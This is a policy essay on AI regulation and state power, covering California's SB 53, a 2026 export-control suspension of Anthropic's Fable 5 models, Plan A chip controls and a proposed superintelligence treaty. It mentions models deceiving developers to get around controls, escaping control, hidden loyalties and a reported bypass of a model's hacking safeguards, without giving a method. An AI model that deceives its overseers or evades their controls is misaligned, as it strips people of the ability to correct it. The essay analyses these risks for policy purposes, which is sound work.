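Patel's essay makes the most forceful objection to Ball's strategy. He thinks terms such as "catastrophic risk", "threats to national security" and "autonomy risk" are so open to interpretation that a law built on them would hand "a fully loaded bazooka" to a future leader who wanted power. A model that tells users the government's tariffs are misguided could count as deceptive, one that refuses to help with mass surveillance could count as a threat to national security, and any that disobeyed the government because of its own sense of right and wrong could count as an autonomy risk. He says officials have already stretched laws that have nothing to do with AI, so nobody should give them one designed to control it.

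The objection is fairly weak against the law California passed. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in particular ways, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. Neither giving advice about tariffs nor refusing an order meets this definition by itself. Deception counts as a reportable incident only if the model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a higher catastrophic risk.

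SB 53 also gives officials little power even if they stretch the definition. They can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish or report, or for breaking its own published framework, but they cannot stop it from releasing a model. A state agency recommends updates to the definitions every year, but any change requires a vote of the legislature.

Wiblin gives a more general reply to the same suspicion. The investor Marc Andreessen had turned it into a charge of hypocrisy against people who wanted government control of AI and then opposed it at the Pentagon. Wiblin says someone can let a fire chief close streets for public safety and still object when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes. This answers the hypocrisy charge, but Patel asks a harder question: whether anyone should create the office of fire chief when the next chief may be corrupt. As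 with the two rulings on Anthropic's label, the answer depends largely on how narrow the grounds for the chief's orders are and how quickly a judge can overturn them.

Patel's own examples can be used both for and against early AI rules. The government threatened Anthropic with laws written for foreign hardware and steel mills, so having no AI law did not protect the company. He admits that governments will regulate AI in some way and that he doesn't know how to design a regulator they won't be tempted to abuse. He would instead ban specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, as societies banned particular weapons without taking over all of industry. He would also pass laws limiting the government's own use of AI. Ball argues in his framework that rules on uses can easily become onerous and would still not be enough for the most capable systems. Limits on government use are compatible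 with everything Ball wants, and they would do more than any disclosure law to restrain the officials Patel fears.

Patel's objection is strongest against licensing. He quotes Anthropic's suggestion that the regulation of nuclear energy or finance may be the right comparison for the most advanced AI. If an official misreads SB 53 and fines a company, the company can contest the fine in court while its model stays on sale. Under a licensing law, the same mistake can keep the model off the market until the company wins, and a six-month delay may be enough to ruin an AI product.

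## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 as a test of early rules

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company had to shut both down for everyone. The department did this without any licensing law. It was the kind of emergency control that Ball and Cowen feared, and it came ten days after President Trump approved a voluntary scheme for reviewing new models.

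### Four weeks in June

The White House had considered a stronger plan. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that a May draft allowed for a voluntary 90-day review, and that the administration withdrew the draft after Sacks urged Trump to reconsider.

Trump's June 2 order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a framework through which developers could offer a model for testing up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough to qualify. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorized a mandatory license or approval before release. The White House said that overseeing all new models would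 have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, Londoño of the Cato Institute called the order "a step in the right direction" but worried that it was vague about how the agency would choose models.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both models share the same underlying system, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

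At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, three days after Fable 5 became available, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company immediately needed a license before it could let foreign nationals use either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. It had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide.

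The two sides disagree about what led to the letter. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against use in hacking. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that, according to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and acted only when the company refused. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find.

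Anthropic later tested this claim and found that several less capable models, including one from a Chinese company, could do the same things. Johnson, in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, also describes the abilities in Amazon's report as unremarkable "by all accounts". Anthropic has the stronger technical argument, but it may still have turned down a reasonable request. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

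Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls entirely. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The filter also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often.

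At the same time, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research with the government. Some of this continued earlier cooperation. But a company is not in a strong position to refuse such commitments while officials can switch off its main product, and early access is also the first step toward soft nationalization.

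The German broadcaster DW reported that a competitor, OpenAI, was also asked to limit the release of its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. The British testers' cases of unsanctioned attacks included some involving the model's Sol version. A request leaves even less for outsiders to examine than a private letter, because there may be no legal order for a court to review.

### Treating a chatbot as an export

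Lutnick relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of his department, can tell a single company by private letter that it now needs a license for a particular export. These "is informed" letters take effect without public notice or comment. According to Just Security, Commerce had used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

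The rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lutnick's letter covered foreign engineers in Anthropic's offices through this "deemed export" rule.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* offers reasons to doubt that the law gave Commerce this much power. One provision that Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses in listed countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners of every nationality and did not identify the military uses that worried him. People who use Fable 5 online also never receive the model itself, only its answers, and BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

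The government's best answer is that access to a model can amount to release because of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the first model's answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can, with difficulty, recover a program's source code from its machine-readable form, yet the deemed-export rule excludes that form.

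Rozenshtein thought the order had at least a plausible legal basis, unlike the supply-chain label in the Department of War dispute. But he noted that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. That would leave the order in the uncertain territory that Justice Jackson described in the steel seizure case. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may have little reason to rule on the order.

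### The process Anthropic asked for

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications but need not sign off on "is informed" letters (S&P Global, 2026). Four members of the House, two from each party, had already sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked who had tested the model, whether rival models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to lift the controls. Under a well-designed procedure, the department would have answered most of these questions before the shutdown.

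Anthropic said the government should have the power to block a model under "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had made the same case in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* two days before the letter arrived. He compared frontier models to airplanes and wanted outside experts to test each model, with the government able to stop or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favoritism. A more detailed proposal, which the company published alongside the essay under the same title, calls for limits on the agency's discretion.

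| | The June 12 letter | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | A national-security concern, without specific details | A significant risk of catastrophe involving biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or automated research that speeds up these dangers |
| Evidence | Verbal, according to Anthropic | Published tests and a review by independent evaluators |
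| Developers covered | Anthropic alone | Those that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research |
| Checks on officials | No published criteria and no interagency review | Procedural, judicial and structural safeguards |

The proposed law probably would not have led to the same shutdown, because a bypass that gives users nothing beyond what weaker models already offer is unlikely to count as a significant risk of catastrophe. But the law would have prevented the shutdown only if it also removed the Commerce Department's power to send such letters. Otherwise, officials could still use export controls when the evidence was too weak for the new law.

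Trump's June order had this gap. It left agencies' existing powers untouched and created no rights that anyone could enforce against the government in court. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls Lutnick's letter "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed". That fairly describes the letter's effect, but legally, Trump had said only that one section of his order did not authorize a license, and Lutnick relied on a different authority.

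### What the case says about a statute

Safety advocates can cite the suspension as an example of the government controlling AI without a proper law. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write meaningful standards and a defined process if officials are going to switch models on and off. The Atlantic Council wants the Commerce Department to publish its criteria for restricting a model already in use, and then wants Congress to make those criteria law. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, wrote in a public post quoted by Johnson that the Biden administration's proposed rules had been "flawed and overly complex" but at least predictable.

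Kessler's testimony supports this argument more than he probably intended. He said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", although his own bureau had just imposed one of the most drastic restrictions any AI company has faced. A government that dislikes regulation can still exercise a great deal of control, so counting AI laws is a poor way to measure state power.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless argues in the government's defense that if officials feared a bypass could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and judge the technical merits later. This is a good reason for having an emergency power, because a hacker can do a lot of damage in the weeks an ordinary hearing might take.

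The need to act quickly is a weaker defense of the power Lutnick used, because officials can act first and still give their reasons afterward. A statute could let them stop a model for, say, 72 hours, then require them to show their evidence to a judge or restore access. The delay also harmed security. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement by a group of security researchers, points out that many people who maintain widely used software rely on AI to find flaws before attackers do, and that many of them are not American citizens. The group accepts that governments may regulate AI companies and objects mainly to how this government did it.

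### Whether Anthropic invited it

Critics of the safety movement think Anthropic invited the suspension. The company had said publicly that Mythos-class models could find serious flaws in every major operating system, and its chief executive had just asked for the government to have the power to block releases. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* quotes the OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, who compared Anthropic's message to telling people that it has built a bomb and will sell them a shelter. According to the article, companies that market their products through fear make the government more likely to believe them and restrict the products.

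The criticism is partly right. Officials would hardly have been so alarmed by a bypass of Fable 5 if they had thought it was an ordinary programming tool, and much of what they knew about its abilities came from Anthropic. Amodei also lists chip export controls among the policies that Anthropic and other safety advocates had supported. The government already used "is informed" letters to enforce those controls. People who support using the letters to keep chips from Chinese buyers should expect officials to find other uses for them.

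The request for a blocking power did not necessarily cause the shutdown. Congress had not enacted Amodei's proposal, and Lutnick acted under a 2018 law and regulations written for other purposes, after Amazon's report triggered the shutdown. Staying silent about the danger would not clearly have been better, because the model's abilities were real and a government that discovered them by itself might have reacted more harshly. The narrower lesson for advocates is to describe a danger precisely enough for an official to tell a serious bypass from a minor one. Anthropic began drafting a scale for this with other companies only after the shutdown.

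The draft scale rates a bypass on four questions: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily other people can find it. Anthropic's account of the Amazon report implies a low score on at least the first. If the government and industry had already agreed on such a scale, officials would have had to explain why a low-scoring bypass justified a worldwide shutdown. A published scale can therefore protect developers from the state as well as protecting the public, although a company that helps write it has an interest in scoring its own failures as less serious than they are.

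### The rules that already existed

Skeptics of Ball's argument can reply that light rules were already in place and did not prevent the suspension. California's disclosure law had been in force since January, and Trump had signed his voluntary scheme ten days before the letter. If modest rules calm officials, these should have had some effect.

The suspension was not much of a test of either rule. A state law cannot bind the Commerce Department, and the federal scheme barely existed, since officials had until August 1 to design it. Anthropic's cooperation without any scheme is better evidence for the skeptics. In the weeks before launch, the company worked with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. This was the kind of voluntary cooperation that Trump's order encourages, but it did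 not keep officials from acting three days after the release.

One emergency order is only mild evidence against light rules that were expected only to reduce the risk of one. Suppose, with invented figures, that light rules either cut the yearly chance of an emergency order from 30 to 20 percent or do nothing, and that a reader considers these equally likely. If an emergency order comes in a year when light rules are in place, her confidence that the rules help should fall from 50 percent to 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.30), or 40 percent. The 2026 suspension should lower it by less than that, because the federal scheme was unfinished.

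The same caution applies to Ball's forecast. The case shows that federal officials can already take a leading model off the market within hours, and that a large company will comply. It can't show how often they will do it, or whether they were reacting to AI in general or to Anthropic in particular. Hegseth, who had clashed with Anthropic over military contracts, celebrated the order. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that the government singled out the lab widely seen as caring most about safety. The request to OpenAI counts against the idea that this was only a feud, although Anthropic was the one that received an order.

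In July, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next company come forward under the voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that his bureau can restrict a company's models if it stays out, and that the industry now knows this, S&P Global reports. Participation is therefore only formally voluntary. On the non-domination view, this is worse than an explicit legal duty, which at least defines when a company has complied.

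### Did the testing center shorten the shutdown?

Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models but does not license them. If its work brought Fable 5 back sooner, that would support the case for institutions with limited powers, because expert testing can reassure nervous officials.

Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which makes it plausible that the center helped. But Anthropic's own product was at stake, and it does not say when the center reached its view. In his public announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick credited BIS's evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that the models would end up in the wrong hands.

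Several other things could have ended the shutdown after 18 days. Anthropic had built the new filter and made its promises. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick cited "significant progress" in talks with the company in his June 26 letter, along with its commitment to work with the government on standards for releasing the models. June 26 was also the four House members' deadline for answers to their questions, which may be a coincidence. According to Rozenshtein, both sides also wanted a quick end, the government because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry.

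CAISI's role at the start is also unclear. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that risk assessment was CAISI's job, so the center may have supplied some of the grounds for the order. Alternatively, Lutnick may have overridden his own testers' finding that the old safeguards were strong, or acted before they finished their assessment. A testing center protects developers from hasty orders only if officials must consult it before acting, and the law behind "is informed" letters did not require that. Congress could add such a requirement without giving anyone a new power over AI companies.

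### Have light rules calmed the demand for harsh ones?

Trump's order did not satisfy most people who wanted stronger measures. Daily and colleagues report that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, promptly said he "would go farther" and make such reporting and monitoring mandatory through a bill he had written with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. Sanders said the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans".

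In September Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, whose list of forbidden "precursor" traits would cover systems leading laboratories already build. The bill would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to the Reason article on it. On November 12 the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in the Senate, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026).

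Like Lutnick's letter, the lawsuit applies general law to a purpose its drafters probably never imagined. The plaintiffs rely on California's rules against unfair business practices. The state's disclosure law did not keep them from asking a court for a halt. They also cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity, which supports the critics' point that talk of danger has consequences the speakers do not control.

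This sequence is weak evidence against the claim that modest rules reduce demand for strict ones, because Sanders had called for a moratorium on building data centers before Trump signed anything and was never likely to be content with voluntary testing. An average calming effect like the one Malhotra and his colleagues found can exist even if a determined minority asks for more. A fair test would compare undecided voters or legislators in states with and without disclosure laws, before and after those laws passed. The ban's failure to become law so far is not evidence for the calming effect either, because most bills fail, especially broad ones.

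Federal law has also offered little reassurance. According to Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Off Switch*, a discussion draft to create a national framework and override state laws on model development for three years appeared in June, the same week as the shutdown. The bipartisan bill for compulsory outside audits followed in July. By early December, Londoño was urging the new Congress to pass light-touch rules, and Casar wanted it to ban AI systems from building better AI.

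The shutdown may have done more than any safety campaign to make written rules attractive to people who distrust the state. At Kessler's hearing, a Democrat complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to single companies. A Republican, Keith Self, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement, for which the bureau was seeking $301 million, up from $122 million. But Ball's strategy depends on legislators defining the state's role before the security agencies become alarmed. The next Congress will write its rules after those agencies have already been alarmed once and have learned how quickly an export letter works.

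## Whether strong controls require a surveillance state

The order against Claude Fable 5 lasted 18 days and named one company. The strongest AI safety proposals would limit AI across most of the world for ten years or more, and many critics doubt that governments could enforce such limits without watching everyone. If the critics are right, people who support AI safety for the sake of liberty can defend disclosure laws but would have to give up chip controls and an international ban.

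### When one person could destroy everything

Michael Huemer, a libertarian philosopher at the University of Colorado who dislikes surveillance, wrote one of the clearest arguments for it in *The Case for Tyranny* (2020) and asked readers to find a way out of the argument. He observes that technology keeps letting people achieve larger effects at lower cost, and that people can use almost any powerful tool to do harm. Until now, only governments could kill more than a few thousand people at once. If the trend continues, a single person will one day be able to kill everyone cheaply, and among 8 billion people somebody will want to.

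Suppose one person in a billion would use such a weapon (an invented figure). If all 8 billion people could get it, the chance that somebody would use it is about 99.97 percent. If only 10,000 could, the chance is about 0.001 percent. Safety therefore depends much more on how many people have access than on how good people are on average.

Huemer considers three responses to dangerous technologies. Governments could restrict only the most dangerous ones, as they do with nuclear weapons, but they may not foresee every danger. Engineers could build defenses, but destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them. The third response is to monitor everyone all the time, especially government officials. Huemer also leaves a blank space for readers to fill in with a better idea.

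Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. "By default" means in the world as it is, with limited policing, weak global government and people with all kinds of motives. Humanity has never drawn a black ball, but it might have if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials. Bostrom thinks surviving one would take far stronger policing and global government. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and acknowledges that a despot could misuse such a system.

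One of Huemer's readers objected that the state has been the best tool for destroying whole peoples. Huemer agreed, but replied that this doesn't help stop a lone attacker. Another reader proposed heavy liability instead of surveillance. If gun makers had to pay for every wrongful shooting, he wrote, they would build the best background-check system ever. That would still be surveillance, though companies would do it instead of the state. Apocalypse insurance could have the same effect, since an insurer would want to know who was using a developer's models.

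The argument applies more to using AI models than to training them. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, so few organizations can do it, and inspectors can look for the chips. Using an open-weight model takes only a download and some rented computing power. If such a model could help an amateur make a plague, its users would be in the position that Huemer describes. Supporters of strong controls want to apply them at the chip factory, or before a company releases a model, so that nobody has to watch the users.

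### Plan A

The most detailed proposal of this kind is Plan A, from *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group makes forecasts, but it presents this scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China jointly slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The two governments don't trust each other, so each has to be able to check what the other is doing.

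Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and contributed some of the text of Plan A, defends its chip rules in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He lists them:

- Factories that make AI chips register with the government and admit inspectors.
- Companies that buy the chips do the same, and they need permission to resell them.
- Data centers that house the chips register, admit inspectors and protect themselves well against hackers.
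- The chips eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt them at any time. Cruder kill switches would serve until the software is ready.
- Data centers that train AI publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and let someone verify that they are running the code they claim to run.

The two governments would also have to find the chips that companies already own. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that most of them sit in enormous data centers that are hard to hide, and that sales records lead to the rest. The forecasters estimate that governments could trace 98.5 percent of the chips. They think a country that hid the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the project's members say they had different intuitions about secret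 projects and remain quite uncertain.

Nobody would need a license for a phone or laptop. A leading AI chip, Nvidia's H100, costs about $40,000, and Alexander says training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. Inspectors can count the chips that a frontier model needs, which is a good answer to Thierer's point that they cannot count code. The need for these chips also weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that AI has no bottleneck like enriched uranium, though only for training the strongest models.

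### What Alexander counts as the cost

Alexander says regulation can reduce liberty directly, by keeping people from what they want, or indirectly, through its enforcement. The American ban on cocaine did both, by keeping people from the drug and by leading to no-knock raids and drug-sniffing dogs at airports. He expects chip rules to work more like the rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, an anxiety drug. Factories and pharmacies register, accept inspections and guard against theft, and pharmacists record each sale in a database that doctors across the state can read. A month's supply of Xanax still costs $14. Doctors and patients put up with paperwork and occasional shortages, but most other people never notice the system.

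The comparison is fair about inspections. Plan A is even milder in one way, because the medicine database records individual patients while the chip registry would list companies. But no rival government has the power to shut down a drug factory. On the non-domination view, a data center that Washington or Beijing may halt at any time is like the flat whose landlord keeps a key. Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that a switch stopping everyone's chips, including those of the government that uses it, gives its holder much less power than one that can stop only its opponents' chips.

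Alexander admits that the chip industry would face much heavier regulation, consumers might pay a temporary tax on computers, and companies would stop training new open-weight models.

He estimates that the chip industry would move from about the 50th percentile of regulatory burden among American industries to about the 95th. These numbers are guesses. His own guess was from the 40th to the 75th, a chip expert's was from the 20th to the 95th, and Claude Fable's was from the 60th to the 97th. The effect on prices is probably small. If the rules made chips 5 percent more expensive, the usual fall in the cost of computing, about 30 percent a year, would cancel the increase in roughly seven weeks. But these percentiles measure the burden on one industry, while people who fear a surveillance state worry about what officials could do to everyone else.

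The tax would take effect only if production of phones and computers were on track to roughly double from its present level, which Alexander expects in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. Governments would then limit production by selling permits, or manufacturers would redesign their chips so that nobody could train AI on them. Alexander thinks manufacturers would choose the redesign. A libertarian might object to the redesign more than to the tax, since people would own computers built to keep them from running certain programs.

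Plan A also goes well beyond chips. It would confine rapid AI-driven industrial growth to special economic zones that all the parties monitor heavily. Around 2040, once researchers were very sure that AI systems were trustworthy, governments would give those systems the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, while people kept control of everyday policy. Alexander presents this as protection against coups and wars. On Sparrow's account, it would deliberately give humanity a master, which would reduce freedom far more than any chip registry.

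### The end of new open-weight models

After 2030, the United States and China would stop letting big companies train new open-weight models, but nobody would search computers for old ones. Alexander says the ban would be a real loss of freedom, but doubts it would be a large one. Training a recent open-weight model costs more than $100 million, and he asks whether companies would still give their models away if training cost $10 billion. If they wouldn't, the ban would take little away from people and also achieve little. It matters only if some company would still release its model, and then people would lose something valuable.

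Alexander also expects governments to restrict these models anyway. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic could add a filter to its model, but nobody can add one to a model that people have already downloaded. The AI Futures Project gives a related reason in *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, its reply to a critic who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind. Removing the safeguards from a finished model takes far less computing power than training a new model from published code.

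Plan A would make companies publish their research rather than their model weights, so that any company with enough chips could build a similar model. The forecasters expect this to leave about ten companies in three to six countries with at least a quarter of the leader's computing power by 2035. That would protect against rule by one company. But hobbyists would need a company to run a published algorithm for them, while they could run a downloaded model themselves. Alexander himself worries that America could make foreign companies block American customers.

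The project argues that published research is better than published weights for checking a model for hidden loyalties, because people can read code and data more easily than billions of trained numbers. One reader replied that he would rather have the weights, since researchers have more techniques for examining them. One of the plan's authors then conceded that the public would not see most of the training data directly. Neither could show which kind of openness makes a hidden loyalty easier to find.

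### The chip rules of January 2026

Alexander says that the Trump administration quietly adopted five chip controls in January 2026 that go as far as many of those in Plan A, and that he heard no protest from the people who now call Plan A dystopian. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), mostly confirms his list.

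| Alexander's description | What the official text requires |
|---|---|
| Chipmakers check their customers' identities as a bank would | The exporter submits the buyer's procedures for screening out forbidden users |
| Customers check their own customers | The exporter lists remote users from eight places, including China and Russia |
| Nobody passes on trained models without informing the government | A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass models trained on them to undisclosed users without authorization |
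| Customers' customers keep the chips physically secure | The exporter describes physical security at the company that receives the chips |
| An outside laboratory tests all chips | An independent American laboratory reviews every shipment but may test a sample |

The rule is narrower than his account suggests, though. It covers only exports to China and Macau of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, and it replaced a policy of refusing such sales by default. The bureau expected about 100 more license applications a year as a result. An American company that buys the same chips for a data center in Ohio faces none of these conditions. Libertarians had little reason to protest a rule that made trade easier, so if they were silent, as Alexander says, that doesn't show they are inconsistent.

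The rule is better evidence that officials can check on chip buyers without entering anyone's home. It also shows how easily such a system gives officials discretion. The bureau may disqualify a testing laboratory "at any time and for any reason", and it issued the rule without first asking for public comment.

Alexander adds that AI companies already watch their users. After a gunman killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned his account months earlier, and that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities. Plan A would instead require consumer AI services to keep no records of conversations. A country without chip controls does not necessarily have more privacy than one with them, although existing surveillance does not justify adding more.

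### Searches and existing powers

The writer and investor Ramez Naam, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, makes one of the more careful objections. Naam accepts that Plan A is well intentioned and supports outside audits of AI companies, but he thinks the plan violates at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments and is "a recipe for authoritarianism". He would change his mind if he saw evidence of both rapid AI progress and a danger of losing control.

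The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court has long let officials inspect some heavily regulated businesses without a warrant, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it counted only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and running a junkyard. It struck down a law that made hotels show their guest lists to the police on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to have a neutral official review the demand first. Chip inspections could probably pass this test if Congress let data centers seek such a review. Inspections by Chinese officials on American soil would be more unusual, though the United States accepted Soviet and Russian inspectors under its nuclear arms treaties.

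The AI Futures Project replies that the government can already see what goes on in data centers if it wants to, and can use the Defense Production Act or export controls against any AI company. It argues that Plan A would spread power, because the public and foreign governments would see what only American officials can see today. One reader answered that using the existing powers takes political capital, and that the government might lose in court. Events in 2026 support the reader. Judge Lin blocked one of the administration's measures against Anthropic, and objections from Congress and the industry gave officials reasons to end the Fable 5 suspension quickly. A permanent inspection system would remove some of these obstacles, so its designers would have to replace them with formal limits.

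### Force that people can see coming

Yudkowsky defends an international ban without denying that it rests on force. He opens *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) with the libertarian observation that governments back every tax bill with guns. He thinks lawful force differs from banditry because people can predict and avoid it. It comes from a few sources whose rules anyone can learn, and a person who pays the tax does not get shot. He concedes that such force can still be unjust, as when a lord takes two thirds of a peasant's harvest.

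Yudkowsky sorts harms by who bears them. If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, the matter is between them and the company. If it endangers people nearby, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can try different laws, and people can choose where to live. If it can kill people on the other side of the planet, governments have to settle the matter by treaty. He puts superintelligence in this last group, so a ban in one country would not protect even that country. He wants expensive AI chips gathered in a limited number of data centers under international supervision.

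This is a sensible way to match the size of a government to the size of a problem, and many libertarians would accept the first two steps. But the third is so broad that a world government could use it to claim authority over most of industry, since carbon dioxide and new viruses also harm people far away. The principle needs a threshold for how likely and how severe the harm must be, and Yudkowsky's own threshold depends on his near certainty that superintelligence would kill everyone.

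He also wants governments to state their threats plainly. If North Korea built an unmonitored data center with stolen chips, the great powers should warn that they will destroy it with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. He recalls that Hitler may have invaded Poland partly because he misread polite British warnings as weakness. A clear threat is easier for a government to avoid, but the technicians on the night shift, who may have no say in their government's choice, could not avoid it so easily.

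### A treaty that limits research

Yudkowsky's institute has drafted the kind of treaty he has in mind. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades. Their draft sorts training runs by the number of computing operations they use:

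- Anyone may train a model with fewer than 10^22 operations.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer has to hand over its code and data for review and use only approved techniques.
- Above 10^24, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

This treaty would ban training at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the level at which California's disclosure law starts to apply. Owners of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them into a monitored facility within 120 days. They would still own the chips and could use them remotely. Governments would look for hidden chips through sales records, power use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and police investigations.

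The treaty falls short of Yudkowsky's own standard of predictable force in several places. An inspector from either the United States or China could refuse a medium-sized training run. The article requires written approval for these runs, but the commentary says they need only be reported, and a developer would need to know which is right. The head of the treaty's technical body could change the limits overnight, including the boundaries of forbidden research, and the changes could stand for up to thirty days before the two governments had to agree. Emergency powers like these may be useful against a fast-moving technology, but they would let the rules change before people could learn them.

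The treaty would also prohibit research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the rules harder to verify. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, gathering intelligence and rewarding whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues do not enjoy proposing this and hope to keep the ban narrow. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

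Alexander argues that officials would audit factories and data centers and leave everyone else alone, but his defense does not extend to this ban, because nobody can enforce a ban on ideas by auditing factories. Officials would need to know what particular people were working on and whom they had told. Even if that involved only 20,000 researchers, they would live under something close to the surveillance that critics fear, and students who wanted to join them would have to learn which questions were illegal.

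Liberals have sometimes accepted limits on speech that helps people do harm. Mill thought a newspaper should be free to claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the police could punish someone for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Publishing a recipe for a nerve agent is more like speaking to the mob. Most AI research is less like it, because an improved training method also makes translation and medical software cheaper. American courts would also be a serious obstacle to restricting publication. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, though the government may still regulate it for strong enough reasons.

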